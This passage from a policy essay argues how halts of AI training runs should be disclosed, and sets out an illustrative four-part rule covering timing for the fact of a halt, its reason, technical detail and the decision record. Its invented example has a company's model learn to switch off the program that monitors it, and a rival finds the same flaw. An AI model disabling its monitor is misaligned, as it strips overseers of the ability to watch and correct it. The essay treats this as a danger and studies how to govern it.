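A central bank can publish total lending without naming borrowers because thousands of banks might have borrowed, although investors can sometimes identify a large one. Totals would hide AI companies less well because there are only a handful of leading developers. If an agency announced that one of five unnamed companies had stopped a major training run, the other four would have good reason to say it wasn't them, and the fifth company's silence would identify it within a few days.

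Halts are also harder to keep secret than loans. A few people in a bank's treasury department can arrange an overnight loan, but everyone working on a major run knows when the developer stops it. After its November delay, Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its leading model, after its own researchers raised concerns. Some of these people will talk, and Anthropic's proposals would protect whistleblowers. A share sale can also force a disclosure, as Anthropic's did in October. A two-year delay would therefore often end early, at an unplanned time.

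Finally, a halted developer, unlike a bank that takes an emergency loan, may want to disclose what happened. A law that made every halt confidential for two years would have stopped Anthropic from announcing its November delay, and its competitors would have had no example to follow. Any delay should apply to the authorities that receive the information, and the developer should be free to describe its own halt unless the details would help somebody cause harm.

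### An invented halt under a four-part rule

These arguments reach different conclusions about delay because they concern different information. Rivals and the public need to know quickly that a company has stopped. Other developers need the reason, attackers must not get the method, and anyone checking for favouritism needs the record of the decision. A rule could set a separate disclosure date for each kind of information. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends something similar for security programmes, with developers describing them to the public in general terms and giving details to a government agency on request.

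The following rule is only an illustration. Its 15-day limit comes from California's law on AI incidents, its 90-day and 30-day periods from Project Zero, and its early access for legislators from the Dodd-Frank Act. The combination does not appear in any of those sources, and the other periods are guesses. The rule would apply to any halt that an authority orders, and to any voluntary halt of more than a week that affects one of a developer's most capable models. The one-week threshold excludes the 30-minute pauses that follow a false alarm.

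Suppose a company called Larch is training a model with a new method. On Monday 1 March 2027, an evaluator working inside Larch finds that the model has learned to switch off the program that monitors it. The same day, the government's AI agency orders Larch to stop the run.

| Information | Who receives it first | Public release | Limit on extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact: Larch's name, what it stopped, the date, and later the date of any restart | The agency and other leading developers, within 24 hours | After 3 days, on 4 March | One extension of 14 days, to 18 March |
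| The general reason: a model evaded monitoring during training | The same recipients, within 72 hours | After 15 days, on 16 March | One extension of 30 days, to 15 April |
| The technical detail: the training method and how the model disabled the monitor | The agency and the evaluators at once, and other developers as far as they need it to protect themselves | 30 days after a fix, or after 90 days if there is none, on 30 May | Six months at a time, with new evidence each time; after two years, only a court may extend, for a year at a time |
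| The decision record: the order, the evidence, the alternatives considered, and the treatment of other companies | An independent auditor and the heads of two legislative committees, within 7 days | After one year, on 1 March 2028 | One extension of a year, to 1 March 2029, with technical passages following the rule for technical detail |

An independent panel would decide on every extension of the delay except those reserved for a court. The agency or Larch could request an extension, but would have to show what harm publication would do and why leaving out a few details would not prevent it. Larch could announce the halt and the general reason for it at any time.

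In this example, nobody asks to delay the first announcement, and the public learns on 4 March that Larch has stopped. Other developers learned the general reason some hours earlier. One of them, Alder, checks its own monitor and finds that its model, like Larch's, could switch the monitor off. Larch repairs its monitor on 20 April, so the description of the flaw comes out on 20 May.

The training method is a harder case because no fix would make it safe for a stranger to use. The agency asks the panel to keep it secret, and the panel agrees until 30 November. If the method is still dangerous then, the agency has to make its case again. Under this rule, a method that stays dangerous could remain secret for many years, but only if the agency keeps making its case.

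The auditor receives the decision record on 8 March and notices that Alder has been using the same training method as Larch without being ordered to stop. There may be a good explanation, such as a smaller model or a better monitor. The auditor can ask the agency for it while Larch's run has been idle for only a week, and can go to court if the agency has none. If the auditor had no right to do this, early access would achieve little, and Larch would have to wait a year for the public to see the record.

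The rule has several weaknesses. Larch might avoid it by calling a voluntary halt a change of schedule, so the evaluators would need a duty to report what they saw. The general reason for the halt might also reveal too much if the danger were very simple. And because competitors receive notice within 24 hours, Alder would know that Larch had stopped at least two days before the public did. That is long enough for Alder to speed up its own work, or to trade on the news if Larch has listed shares. A legislator could close that gap by requiring the halt to be made public as soon as competitors are told, but Larch would then lose the few days in which it could secure its systems.
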